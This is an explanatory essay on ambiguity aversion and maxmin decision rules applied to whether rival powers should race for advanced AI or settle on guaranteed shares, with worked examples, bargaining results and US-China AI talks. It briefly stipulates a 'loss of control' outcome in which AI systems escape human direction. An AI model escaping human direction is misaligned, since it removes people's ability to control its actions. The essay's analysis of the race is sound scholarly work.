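# Ambiguity Aversion and Worst-Case Reasoning in the Choice Between Racing for Advanced AI and Settling

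## What is being chosen, and what makes the uncertainty deep?

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for options with known probabilities over similar options whose probabilities are unknown. Worst-case reasoning means judging an option by its worst possible outcome, rather than by an average over all possible outcomes as in standard decision theory. Both ideas come from economics and statistics, where the usual examples are bets, insurance and investments.

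They also bear on a choice that governments and AI companies now face. A large enough lead in advanced AI might let one party dictate terms to all the others. Nobody has well-founded probabilities for who would get that lead, what it would bring, or whether rivals would keep a promise to share instead. Anyone using a decision rule that requires probabilities would have to assume them, and a rule that doesn't require them may recommend something quite different.

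### Racing, settling or striking first

Racing means developing advanced AI as fast as possible to gain dominance over rivals. The racer hopes for a decisive advantage, a lead large enough for one party to impose its terms on all others. A settlement is an agreement that gives each party a fixed share of future AI-enabled resources, so that they don't compete for all of them. Preventive action is sabotage, coercion or force that stops a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

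The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, counts two races already under way, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Companies can race or agree to share, but in practice only states can use force, so of these competitors only the United States and China have all three options.

The goal of the race is less clear than the word "race" suggests. It is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of valuable tasks and works with some autonomy. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) uses no common definition of AGI or of a race, though several contributors describe a competition for some AGI-enabled weapon that nobody has yet specified. One contributor, the security scholar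 Karl Mueller, points out that preventive action could range from an open military strike to an untraceable cyberattack or assassination. He adds that it doesn't require a real threat, because a state that fears a disarming first strike with AGI may attack even if such a strike is technically impossible.

The most developed proposal for a settlement is *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In the paper's main case, the US and China commit to a division of future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise dominate, and they install automated systems to monitor and enforce the deal.

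### What a gamble is worth

The standard rule for choosing under uncertainty is expected utility. For each option, the party gives every possible outcome a number for how much it values that outcome (the outcome's utility), multiplies each number by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. The option with the highest sum is best.

Utility need not rise in proportion to resources. If each additional unit of resources adds less utility than the one before, the utility curve flattens as it rises and is called concave. A party with a concave utility curve is risk-averse, meaning it would rather receive a gamble's average payoff for certain than take the gamble.

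In an example from Forethought, someone has equal chances of ending up with 100 units or 25, and values any amount at its square root. The expected utility is half of 10 plus half of 5, which is 7.5. A sure 56.25 units would give the same utility, so 56.25 is the gamble's certainty equivalent. The gamble averages 62.5 units, so this person would give up as much as 6.25 units on average to avoid the risk. Suppose a second person with the same preferences gets 25 whenever the first gets 100, and 100 whenever the first gets 25. If they pool their units, each always gets 62.5, with a utility of about 7.91, and both are better off.

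That is a simple version of the case for a settlement. It depends on both people being risk-averse and on the figure of one half.

### Known odds and unknown odds

The probability of one half for a coin toss comes from the coin's symmetry and from long experience of coins. The economist Frank Knight argued in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) that many important decisions have no such basis for assigning probabilities. He reserved "risk" for cases where the distribution of outcomes across a group of instances is known, by calculation or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for cases where no such group exists, usually because the situation is close to unique. Later writers call this Knightian uncertainty, deep uncertainty or ambiguity. From here on, "risk" means uncertainty with known or agreed probabilities, and "ambiguity" means uncertainty for which no single probability is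 well founded.

Knight's admirers tend to skip a qualification he made to his distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty. He thought that in a truly isolated case, whether the odds are measurable makes no difference to how a person acts, because the person turns an opinion into a rough probability and acts on that. The only decision he could imagine an intelligent person treating as isolated was one with a whole fortune, or a life, at stake. A race for a decisive advantage looks very much like such a decision, so on Knight's own account ambiguity might not matter here.

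Forty years later Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, produced the counterexample. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), he asked people to imagine two urns, each with 100 red and black balls. One holds exactly 50 of each colour, and the other holds them in a completely unknown ratio. A correct bet on the colour of a single draw pays $100 and a wrong one pays nothing.

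Most people don't care which colour they bet on within either urn. But for either colour, they would rather bet on the fifty-fifty urn than on the unknown one. Suppose they had some probability *r* in mind for red in the unknown urn. Their choice on red implies that *r* is below 0.5. Their choice on black implies that 1 − *r*, the probability of black, is also below 0.5, so *r* is above 0.5. Since *r* can't be both, no guess about the urn, however pessimistic, would produce these two choices.

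Ellsberg's other case uses a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. He offered two pairs of bets, again for $100.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (unknown) | Yellow (unknown) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| On black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| On red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| On black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People commonly prefer the bet on red to the bet on black, and the bet on black or yellow to the bet on red or yellow. Let *b* and *y* be the probabilities of black and yellow. Preferring red to black means that 1/3 is greater than *b*. Preferring black or yellow to red or yellow means that *b* + *y* is greater than 1/3 + *y*. The *y* terms cancel, which leaves *b* greater than 1/3, so the two inequalities again contradict each other.

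The cancelling step corresponds to the sure-thing principle of Leonard Savage, the statistician behind the best-known axioms for expected utility. Under this principle, an event in which two options pay the same should not influence the choice between them. A yellow ball pays the same under both bets in each pair, yet adding a payoff for yellow reverses most people's preference, because it makes the odds of one bet known and those of the other unknown.

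Risk aversion can't explain this, because the bets involve only two prizes and the proof holds for any utilities that rank $100 above $0. Neither can concern for the worst possible outcome, which is $0 for every bet. The bets differ in their worst credible *odds*. A bet on red has a known 1/3 chance of winning, while a bet on black has a chance anywhere from 0 to 2/3. Maxmin expected utility, the subject of the next section, is a rule built on that difference.

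Ellsberg's evidence was thin by modern standards. He collected answers to hypothetical questions, in his words "under absolutely nonexperimental conditions", though he could cite an almost identical experiment by the economist John Chipman with similar results. He also had a striking list of people who stuck to their choices after he had shown them the contradiction. Some prominent theorists obeyed the axioms, while others broke them cheerfully. Savage himself wanted to go on violating his own principle when Ellsberg last tested him. Many people still chose the fifty-fifty urn when Ellsberg cut its share of winning balls to 49 in 100, but they switched once the odds got bad enough. A few sample draws from the unknown urn reduced people's reluctance to bet on it but did not remove it.

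Ellsberg concluded that people respond to how good the outcomes are, how likely they seem, and how much information lies behind those likelihoods, how reliable it is, and whether it is consistent. He called this quality of the information ambiguity, and noted that it can be high even when information is plentiful, if the sources conflict. He expected ambiguity wherever evidence is scanty or contradictory, or where people's expectations differ widely. His examples included the results of research and development and the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent, both of which are part of a race for advanced AI.

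### What AI rivals cannot know

The most detailed case that the AI race is ambiguous in this sense comes from the engineer Eric Drexler. Drexler, in *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, lists ten things that a leading power can't expect to know in the run-up to transformative AI. Some concern the technology:

- what the next generation of AI will make possible, when, and in what order
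- what military capabilities and countermeasures it will enable
- whether computing power will be a strong bottleneck.

Others concern what each side knows about the other:

- what AI capabilities an adversary has developed on its own
- what it may have acquired through espionage
- what it knows about one's own capabilities
- whether to trust what one's own intelligence agencies claim to know.

The rest are about how the contest might turn:

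- whether AI will expose things that states expected to keep hidden
- whether AI infrastructure is open to a decisive cyberattack
- whether one side could take a decisive lead, and how likely a pre-emptive response would then be.

The items about espionage are the hardest to dismiss. Drexler's example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that came to light in 2023 after years inside critical American infrastructure. A government that hasn't detected such an operation can't tell that its estimate is wrong. Spending more on AI doesn't reduce the uncertainty much either. Drexler expects progress to speed up, and its direction to become harder to predict, as AI automates more of its own development.

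From this Drexler argues that no actor can be justifiably confident of winning. A technical lead may not turn into a military one, because systems that do well under controlled conditions often fail against an opponent who is trying to break them, and many past weapons have performed in unexpected ways. A lead today is also a poor guide to a later conflict between AI-equipped forces, which might involve weapons and tactics that nobody knows yet. Drexler accepts that the gap could eventually grow so large that the winner becomes obvious. But he thinks that moment would itself be dangerous, because the side that saw itself losing might take extreme measures, possibly nuclear ones.

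The argument has a gap here, because showing that nobody can be confident of winning doesn't show that nobody has a well-founded probability of winning. A gambler who bets on a fair coin can't be confident of winning but faces no ambiguity, because the odds are known. Support for the second, stronger claim comes from the part of Drexler's list that undermines the estimates themselves, especially the doubts about espionage and about one's own intelligence.

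Drexler is also less pessimistic about forecasting the long run than about forecasting next year. He thinks the broad capabilities of advanced AI, such as very fast design and production, are fairly predictable, as is the rough order in which they will arrive. If that's right, it is easier to estimate how much there is to gain from advanced AI than to predict who would win the race for it.

Even an enormous lead in AI may not give a state a decisive advantage over a nuclear power. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI won't allow a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, or a perfect defence against one, so the leading state still couldn't safely invade such a rival.

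### But forecasters give numbers

An obvious reply is that analysts often put numbers on questions like these, so a government can use those numbers. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, another co-author of Kreps and colleagues, forecasts that by 2027 AI will be capable of most economically valuable tasks done on a computer. Forethought gives the US and China a 50% chance each, as a working assumption.

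The reply draws on a serious theory, proposed by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and later by Savage, that a person's probabilities can be inferred from the bets they would accept. On this view, a leader can assign probabilities to the outcomes of an AI race without statistics on past races, as long as the leader would accept some odds and refuse others, and these choices are consistent with each other.

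Track records also support the reply. Knight conceded that even when events can't be grouped into a class, one person's judgments can be, and errors across many judgments tend to cancel out. A forecaster whose past estimates were accurate therefore deserves some trust on the next one. The amount of trust depends on whether the next question resembles the earlier ones, and there is no set of past contests for a decisive advantage through AI against which to check a forecaster's estimates.

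Ellsberg anticipated an objection and presented it in his paper as a dialogue. A defender of the axioms objects that the best estimate already includes the bad possibilities at their proper weight, so considering them again counts them twice. The other speaker agrees that he has a best estimate and says he would back it "if we were betting with pennies", but when the stakes are important he also wants to know how much he might reasonably expect to lose if the estimate is poor.

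Both sides accept that a leader can state a probability, but they disagree about whether it should settle the decision alone when several other probabilities seemed almost as good. Published forecasts don't resolve this disagreement. Brundage's forecast is about when a capability will arrive, not who would win, and when experts disagree widely, one expert's precise figure doesn't remove the ambiguity. In the same volume, Sarah Kreps argues that a faster and more transparent race might be safer because it would shorten the period in which rivals misjudge each other, while Brundage thinks that speed is the danger.

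It seems fair to treat the chance of winning as ambiguous but not wholly unknown. A leader can rule out some figures and name a middle one, but the evidence gives no reason to ignore the rest of the range.

### A running example

Forethought's US–China case is simple enough to analyze under every decision rule. Each side now controls 10 arbitrary units of resources. Without a deal, one side gains a decisive advantage and ends up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. Under an even settlement, each gets 5,000.

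Forethought assumes that, for both sides, the utility of an amount is its base-10 logarithm, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

| Outcome | Units | Utility (log10) |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 10,000 | 4 |
| Even settlement | 5,000 | 3.7 |
| Present holdings | 10 | 1 |
| Losing the race | 1 | 0 |
| Loss of control (stipulated) | – | −4 |

The table includes present holdings only for comparison. Forethought assumes that without a deal somebody wins outright, so staying at the present 10 isn't an option. Preventive action has no row because it is a gamble over outcomes like these, with its own doubtful odds.

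If a party's chance of winning is *p*, racing has an expected utility of 4*p*. At even odds that is 2, the same utility as a guaranteed 100 units. The settlement offers fifty times that amount. Racing is better than settling only when *p* exceeds about 0.925.

Two stipulations, neither of them Forethought's, complete the example.

Each side regards every chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.8 as credible, whereas Forethought assumes that both sides agree on a single figure. Such a range of probability assignments is called a set of priors. The bounds are illustrative. They allow either side to be a clear favourite but neither to be sure of the result. A party that wants a single best estimate can still use the midpoint, 0.5.

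Loss of control, in which AI systems escape human direction no matter who built them, has a utility of −4 for both sides. This is as far below losing the race as dominance is above it. Even a 10% chance of loss of control, with otherwise even odds, lowers the expected utility of racing from 2 to 1.4 and the certainty equivalent from 100 units to about 25. The range from 0.2 to 0.8 is for the probability of winning if people stay in control.

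With loss of control set aside, racing looks like this across the range:

| Chance of winning | Certainty equivalent, log10 utility | Certainty equivalent, linear utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 units | 2,001 units |
| 0.5 | 100 units | 5,000.5 units |
| 0.8 | 1,585 units | 8,000 units |

With logarithmic utility, a party prefers the settlement's 5,000 units to racing at every credible chance of winning. Risk aversion alone is enough to make it settle, whether or not it is also averse to ambiguity, so the logarithmic version is a poor test of what ambiguity aversion adds.

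The last column is for that test. A party with linear utility values each unit the same, so it is not risk-averse. For such a party, racing and settling are almost tied at even odds, with racing ahead by half a unit, and the better choice switches in the middle of the credible range. If its best estimate is 0.5 and it still clearly prefers the settlement, risk aversion can't be the reason. The linear version leaves out loss of control because the −4 belongs to the logarithmic scale. That value corresponds to one ten-thousandth of a unit, which a party with linear utility would hardly distinguish from losing the race.

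## When does worst-case reasoning favour a guaranteed share over racing?

Maxmin expected utility is a rule for a party that has a best estimate of its chance of winning but does not trust it. Assume for now that both sides will certainly keep any settlement they sign.

### The rule

The standard statement of the rule comes from two economists, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*. Their decision maker has a utility function *u*, as in expected utility, but a set of priors *C* in place of a single prior. The value of an option *f* is

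*J*(*f*) = the minimum, over every prior *P* in *C*, of the expected utility of *f* under *P*.

To apply the rule, a party calculates each option's expected utility under every prior in the set and scores the option by the lowest result. It then picks the option with the highest score.

The worst-case rule matches the common choices in Ellsberg's three-colour urn. People commonly bet on red over black, and the lowest credible chance of winning is 1/3 for red and 0 for black. They also commonly bet on "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", where the lowest credible chances are 2/3 and 1/3.

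Gilboa and Schmeidler interpret the set of priors in two ways. It can contain the probabilities that seem possible to someone who has too little information to choose one. In a statistical problem, it can contain the distributions that might be producing the data, and their axioms then lead to Abraham Wald's minimax criterion.

Neither reading determines how wide a government's set of priors should be. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem derives the set from preferences. If someone's choices satisfy the axioms, exactly one closed and convex set of priors fits them. A range from 0.2 to 0.8 might therefore reflect thin evidence or a very cautious interpretation of decent evidence, and we can't tell which from the party's choices alone.

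### Why a settlement is a hedge

Maxmin shares most of its axioms with expected utility, such as consistent ranking. The two that set it apart are both about mixtures. With linear utility, a half-and-half mixture of two options yields the average of what they would yield in each case.

Under *uncertainty aversion*, a party that is indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one alone. An expected-utility maximizer would be indifferent between the mixture and either option, but a maxmin party may strictly prefer the mixture, because one option can succeed when the other fails.

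Suppose a party could hold either its own side of the race, which yields 10,000 units if the party wins and 1 if it loses, or a claim on its rival's side, which yields the reverse. If any probability of winning from 0.2 to 0.8 is credible, each option has a lowest expected value of 0.2 × 10,000 + 0.8 × 1, or about 2,001 units. Holding half of each yields 5,000.5 units whoever wins, which differs from the even settlement by only half a unit.

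*Certainty independence* requires that mixing two options with the same constant outcome never reverse a party's preference between them. A party that prefers the settlement to the race must still prefer it if a coin toss could cancel whichever option it chose and leave it with its present 10 units. Expected utility requires the same for mixing with any third option, constant or not. Gilboa and Schmeidler reject this stronger requirement because it ignores hedging.

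On its own, the settlement beats the race by 5,000 units to 2,001. Combining each option with the claim on the rival's side reverses the order. Half the race plus half the claim is a sure 5,000.5 units, while half the settlement plus half the claim is worth only about 3,500 at worst.

This also separates a maxmin party from a pessimist who believes its chance of winning is 0.2. The pessimist would value the claim on the rival's victory at about 8,000 units, while the maxmin party values it at 2,001, the same as its own side of the race.

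### The running example

The certainty equivalent of racing is also the smallest settlement that a party would accept in its place.

| Smallest acceptable settlement | Expected utility at 0.5 | Maxmin, 0.2 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear utility | 5,000.5 units (50%) | 2,001 units (20%) |
| Logarithmic utility | 100 units (1%) | 6.3 units (0.06%) |

With linear utility, maxmin turns a near tie between racing and settling into a clear preference for settling. A party using maxmin accepts any guaranteed share above about 20%, while an expected-utility maximizer with the same midpoint requires half.

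With logarithmic utility, the party would settle anyway, so ambiguity aversion only changes the worst deal it would accept. At a 0.2 chance of winning, racing is worth 6.3 units, less than the 10 units the party holds today. Since Forethought's set-up doesn't let a party keep the status quo, a maxmin party would give up more than a third of its present holdings to avoid the race.

Worst-case reasoning considers only the bottom of the range, so the party would still take a guaranteed 20% share if it learned that its chance of winning might be as high as 0.95. Milder rules also give some weight to the top of the range and lead to less lopsided bargains.

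### How much room is there for a deal?

Both sides must agree to a settlement. If we ignore the loser's single unit, the winner takes everything, and we can measure settlements as shares of the total. We assume that both sides have linear utility, follow maxmin, and think side A's chance of winning lies between *a* and *b*.

- A's lowest credible chance is *a*, so A accepts any share above *a*.
- B wins whenever A loses, so B's lowest credible chance is 1 − *b*, and B accepts any share above 1 − *b*.
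- Together they need *a* + (1 − *b*), which equals 1 − (*b* − *a*).

The amount left over is *b* − *a*, the width of the range. In the running example, each side needs 20%, so 60% is left to bargain over and both would accept any split from 80–20 to 20–80. Two expected-utility maximizers who agree on the odds have no such room, because their chances of winning sum to one. They could both accept only the split that matches the odds, and they would be just as happy to race. If racing itself has drawbacks, avoiding them gives either pair some extra room.

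More ambiguity therefore makes agreement easier, but it doesn't determine how the two sides divide the total. If both put A's chance of winning between 0.5 and 0.9, A needs at least 50% of the total to settle and B needs at least 10%. They must bargain over the remaining 40%, so B could end up with little more than 10%.

Uncertainty about the winner can favour restraint even when nobody is ambiguity averse. The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either race for superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. In the model, pausing is rational under a wider range of conditions when the technology is more uncertain, because neither side can count on winning. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) makes a similar but looser argument that even today's leaders should expect to lose from an uncoordinated race because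 the winner is "radically uncertain".

Both arguments rely on expected losses, most of which come from a catastrophe that would hit winner and loser alike. Without the catastrophe, this kind of uncertainty creates no room for a deal between parties with linear utility. It lowers the favourite's chance of winning towards one half and raises the underdog's by the same amount, so the smallest shares they would accept still add up to everything available. Maxmin creates extra room because the two sides judge the race by different priors, each using the one that is worst for itself.

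The room for a deal that exists when the parties sign may not last. *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (2024) models bargaining with rebels whose strength becomes clear only after the talks. If the uncertainty is too large, no division of resources can guarantee peace, since one side may turn out strong enough to prefer fighting. In the running example, the odds could turn out to be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8, so a split that neither side would ever want to reopen would have to give each of them 80%, which is impossible. The assumption that both sides keep their word sets this problem aside for now.

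### When both sides expect to win

So far, both sides have used the same range of probabilities. Rivals in a race are more likely to disagree, each optimistic about its own chances. Parties with linear utility can still all accept a split as long as the minimum shares they need add up to no more than 100%.

| Each side's view of its own chance | Rule | Each side needs | Together | Room for a deal |
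|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Expected utility | 60% | 120% | None |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | Maxmin | 40% | 80% | 20% |
| 0.55 to 0.65 | Maxmin | 55% | 110% | None |

Each side has a midpoint of 0.6 in all three rows, so the sides are equally optimistic throughout. Sides that admit their chance might be 0.4 can agree, unlike those that treat 0.6 as exact. The last row shows that following maxmin isn't enough for agreement, because each side's range must also extend at least as far below its midpoint as the midpoint is above one half. Two rivals who were each 90% sure of winning would have to concede that their chances might be as low as 50%.

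Optimism is less likely to prevent a settlement if the parties are risk-averse. With the logarithmic utilities of the running example, a party that puts its chance of winning at exactly 0.6 needs only about 2.5% of the total to settle. Even if both parties put their chances at 0.9, each needs about 40%, so they could still agree without any ambiguity aversion.

The middle row is based on a general result about betting. Two sides that race are in effect betting against each other, each staking its share of the future on its own victory. Billot, Chateauneuf and colleagues (2000), in *Sharing beliefs*, asked when people who follow maxmin decline to bet. Under standard theory, risk-averse people who start with sure holdings should bet whenever they disagree about a probability, however slightly. People disagree about many things but rarely bet on them, which the economists take as evidence against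 the standard theory. They suspect people often avoid bets on matters they know little about.

Billot and colleagues consider an economy with one good, whose total amount is the same in every state of the world. Everyone is strictly risk-averse and follows maxmin, and nobody's priors rule out any state. An allocation gives *full insurance* if each person's amount is the same in every state, as under a settlement. An allocation is *efficient* if no other allocation would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. They prove that full insurance is efficient if and only if at least one prior appears in everyone's set.

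To prove one direction, we replace each person's risky holdings with their average under a prior that everyone shares. This is feasible because the total never varies. Nobody is worse off, because the worst-case value of a person's risky holdings can't exceed their expected utility under the shared prior, and a risk-averse person values the sure average at least that highly.

Conversely, if the participants share no prior, some bet always looks favourable to each of them under every prior in that participant's own set. If the stake is small enough, the bet makes all of them better off.

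The optimists who each say 0.4 to 0.8 have some priors in common. A puts its own chance between 0.4 and 0.8, and B's view of its own chance implies that A's lies between 0.2 and 0.6, so the two ranges share every figure from 0.4 to 0.6. Billot and colleagues describe people in this position as in a "grey area" between agreeing and disagreeing, because their beliefs differ but not enough for them to bet against each other. The optimists who each say exactly 0.6 have no prior in common, because A puts its own chance at 0.6 and B's figure implies that it is 0.4.

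The theorem fits the race imperfectly. Efficiency doesn't make a settlement acceptable, since a 95–5 split is efficient but the party with 5% may prefer to race. Settling doesn't strictly require a shared prior either. Two expected-utility maximizers who each put their own chance of winning at 0.4 have different priors, so in the economists' model they would gain by betting on each other's victory. But racing is a bet on oneself, so both would willingly settle. The total to be divided may also depend on whether the parties race or settle. A destructive race would strengthen the case for settling, and a settlement that slowed growth or cost a lot to monitor would weaken it.

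### What abundance adds

Unlike these results, Eric Drexler's argument for sharing depends on the prize being enormous. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk at an effective altruism conference, Drexler (2018) asks what happens to competition over resources if advanced AI expands them a thousandfold.

In the running example, the two sides hold 10 units each today. If the total grows by half and one side takes 90% of it, the other is left with 3 units, down from 10. If the total grows a thousandfold and one side takes 90%, the other still gets 2,000 units, two hundred times what it has now. Drexler concludes that getting a reasonable share of such gains matters far more than getting a larger share.

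Part of this rests on concave utility alone. On the logarithmic scale that Drexler uses, going from half of everything to all of it adds about 0.3, however large the total is. But abundance raises what a party stands to lose, because the loser of the race misses out on a much larger share.

Abundance can raise the chance of winning that would justify refusing an even split. Suppose the loser still falls to 1 unit. With a total of 20 units, a party with logarithmic utility would race only if its chance of winning exceeded about 0.77. After a thousandfold expansion, it would need about 0.93. Only the first threshold falls within the credible range of 0.2 to 0.8, so after the expansion this party can settle without knowing where in that range its chance lies. With linear utility, the threshold stays near one half whatever the size of the total.

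Drexler argues separately that "greed brings risk". A party that tries to take everything provokes resistance, and the expected damage from the conflict outweighs the small extra gain. This argument doesn't depend on concave utility. With linear utility and even odds, any expected loss from conflict favours the settlement, apart from the odd half unit. A party that put its chance of winning at 0.6 would prefer to settle only if it expected conflict to destroy more than 10% of the total. Neither of Drexler's arguments requires ambiguity aversion.

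In a later essay, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler concedes that the logarithmic scale is unrealistic across such a wide range. Most people would be far keener to double an income of $100,000 than to double one of $100 million, though the scale values both equally. If leaders feel the same way, the argument for a secure share is stronger than the logarithm implies. But the argument also depends on leaders facing one decision that covers the whole expansion. A leader who decides one year at a time, with modest growth each year, is closer to the case where the total grows by half.

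A more serious difficulty is that some people want power over others, and the essay acknowledges that abundance doesn't remove this problem. Dominance is the point of racing for a decisive advantage. If a leader values only dominance, even half of an enormous total is worthless to them, and a 0.2 chance of winning is better. In that case maxmin recommends racing too.

### Does ambiguity cause conflict?

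A post titled *Ambiguity causes conflict* starts from a similar bargaining model and reaches the opposite conclusion. In the model, two risk-averse sides dispute something divisible, fighting is costly, and both sides agree on the odds of victory. Dividing the stakes in proportion to those odds is then better for both than war, so if war happens, at least one of the assumptions must be false.

The post's author thinks agreement about the odds is usually what fails. When a third party's commitments are vague, the two sides interpret them differently and so disagree about the balance of power. Before 1914, Britain deliberately kept its understanding with France unclear. German leaders thought Britain would probably stay out of a continental war, while the French expected its support. The author gives similar accounts of the German attack on Poland in 1939, the Shiite uprising in Iraq after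 the Gulf War, and Russia's war in Ukraine.

The post disagrees with the maxmin result partly because it uses "ambiguity" differently. In the post, ambiguity means vague commitments, which do harm by giving the two sides different estimates. When a commenter called uncertainty about the outcome the only reason to fight, the author replied that disagreement is the cause and that uncertainty alone is no reason. The post's belligerents resemble the pair who each put their own chance of winning at exactly 0.6. A maxmin party faced with the same vague commitment would keep a range of estimates, and a wide enough range makes a deal possible again.

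The examples are weak evidence about how often ambiguity leads to war. The author chose them because war broke out, and doesn't compare them with disputes in which commitments were just as vague but peace held.

They still count against the hope that ambiguity will restrain an AI race. If the post's account of 1914 is right, German leaders faced real ambiguity and acted on their best guess anyway. Under maxmin, they would have judged the invasion of Belgium by the highest chance of British intervention that they found credible, and Britain's vagueness would have been a reason not to attack.

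## What if the promise to share might not be kept?

If a rival might break its promise to share, settling is also a gamble, and its odds may be harder to judge than those of racing. Maxmin then no longer automatically favours settling. It can even favour preventive action, which expected utility ranks last on the same evidence.

### Why a leader would break the deal

Suppose the two sides of the running example agree to take 5,000 units each, and some years later one of them becomes sure that it could take all 10,000. Keeping its word would now mean giving up the other 5,000. Forethought doubts that ordinary penalties would stop it from breaking the agreement. States keep agreements partly to protect their reputations and avoid sanctions, but a state that can dominate all the others has little reason to worry about either, and no higher authority can force it to comply.

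Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides would gain if they could bind themselves today, and they may agree completely about the odds. But neither can make a promise that it would still want to keep once it was far ahead. Changing how they split the gains doesn't solve this, because a side that is certain of winning everything gains by breaking any agreement that gives it less. The side that expects to fall behind can foresee this, so it has reason to distrust the agreement and to act while it is still strong.

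Risk aversion makes a power more likely to keep its promise to share. If a power that tries to seize everything and fails is left with 1 unit, it gains from breaking an even settlement only when its chance of success is above the level at which it would have refused to settle. That level is about 0.925 with logarithmic utility and about one half with linear utility. Two risk-averse powers might therefore keep their agreement even if one were well ahead, but not if the leader were almost certain to succeed.

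Companies have an advantage here, since courts can enforce contracts between them. But Forethought doubts that today's courts would uphold a promise to hand over income from resources that nobody owns yet.

### What could hold the parties to it

Forethought's first proposal is balanced growth. Both sides expand in proportion, so that the original balance of power never changes much, and each retaliates if the other grows too fast. In the simplest model of such an arrangement, a breach brings a one-off gain *g* and then costs the cheat *c* in every later period. If *δ* is the weight that a party gives to each period relative to the one before, cheating doesn't pay as long as

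*g* < *cδ* / (1 − *δ*).

Patient parties have a *δ* close to 1, so the right-hand side is large and they cooperate. But if one breach would destroy the rival's ability to retaliate, *c* is zero and patience does not help. The arrangement therefore works only while no single breach can be decisive and each side can see what the other is building.

The closest precedents are the SALT and START treaties on nuclear arsenals, whose parties checked compliance using satellites and, in some cases, on-site inspections. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also limited defences, so that both sides would stay vulnerable to retaliation. But missiles and launchers are relatively easy to count. Forethought warns that a side might secretly build up the key technologies for a breakaway, and the treaties give little reassurance that such cheating would be detected.

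Another option is to agree in stages. A first deal might cover only the resources likely to be useful within 20 years, and commit both sides to negotiate again near the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know what Antarctic resources would be worth to them. Staging limits how much a party can lose by signing one unwise deal. But whoever is stronger at the renegotiation will get better terms, so both sides have a reason to race to be ahead by then, and the first deal may break down as the date approaches.

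The more radical proposals rely on AI. Each side could hand some authority to AI systems that would retaliate against a breach even when retaliation no longer served any purpose. The Soviet "Dead Hand" system for nuclear retaliation was a crude version of this idea. Forethought imagines a much more finely graded version that would respond to small breaches in small ways. Alternatively, each side could install systems that would damage its own assets if it broke the terms. In both cases the rival would have to check what the system would do, which brings back the problem of seeing what the other side has built.

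The two powers could also jointly build an impartial, AI-controlled military force strong enough to deter either of them. Forethought concedes that such a force has never been feasible, because control of it would be the greatest prize in politics. It suggests that jointly designed AI systems could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify, but nobody has built one that two rival powers would trust with an army. A gentler option is for the powers to merge functions gradually until each depends on the other. European Union members merged their trade policy this way, and some also adopted a shared currency.

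Tracking AI chips is a more modest check. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose that governments monitor shipments of advanced AI chips, keep inventories of them, and add features that reveal their location, in order to keep them away from terrorists and small hostile states. The same measures could help two great powers verify a settlement, because a secret project to pull ahead would probably need many chips.

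Hendrycks and colleagues treat adding location features to chips as a well-defined technical problem. They consider the rest of the job much harder, including enforcing export controls and verifying that obsolete chips are no longer in use. Knowing where a chip is also doesn't show what it is computing.

Forethought is unsure whether the promise can be enforced, but is more hopeful than not. It worries that the most promising mechanisms may seem too strange or untested to the people who would have to approve them. The arms-control and Antarctic precedents covered much easier cases, and the AI-run guarantees are still proposals.

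### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have no settlement to enforce. Their talks so far have covered accidents and military control. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Chinese officials at talks in Switzerland in 2024 dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, later said that Chinese officials naturally regard American proposals to limit a capability as a trap. In November 2024 the two governments still agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

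Talks resumed in 2026. In September, as part of their trade consultations, the two sides held what China's commerce ministry called their first AI dialogue (quoted in Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold another exchange in November.

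Much about the channel was still undecided. In the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an investor asked how the text would define an incident and who would staff each end. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. He said both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

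*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, listed what the November round of China-US AI talks might cover. The two sides could agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report and how quickly, and what should happen if someone fails to report. The last item is the closest these talks come to enforcement, but it applies to accidents rather than to a promise to share.

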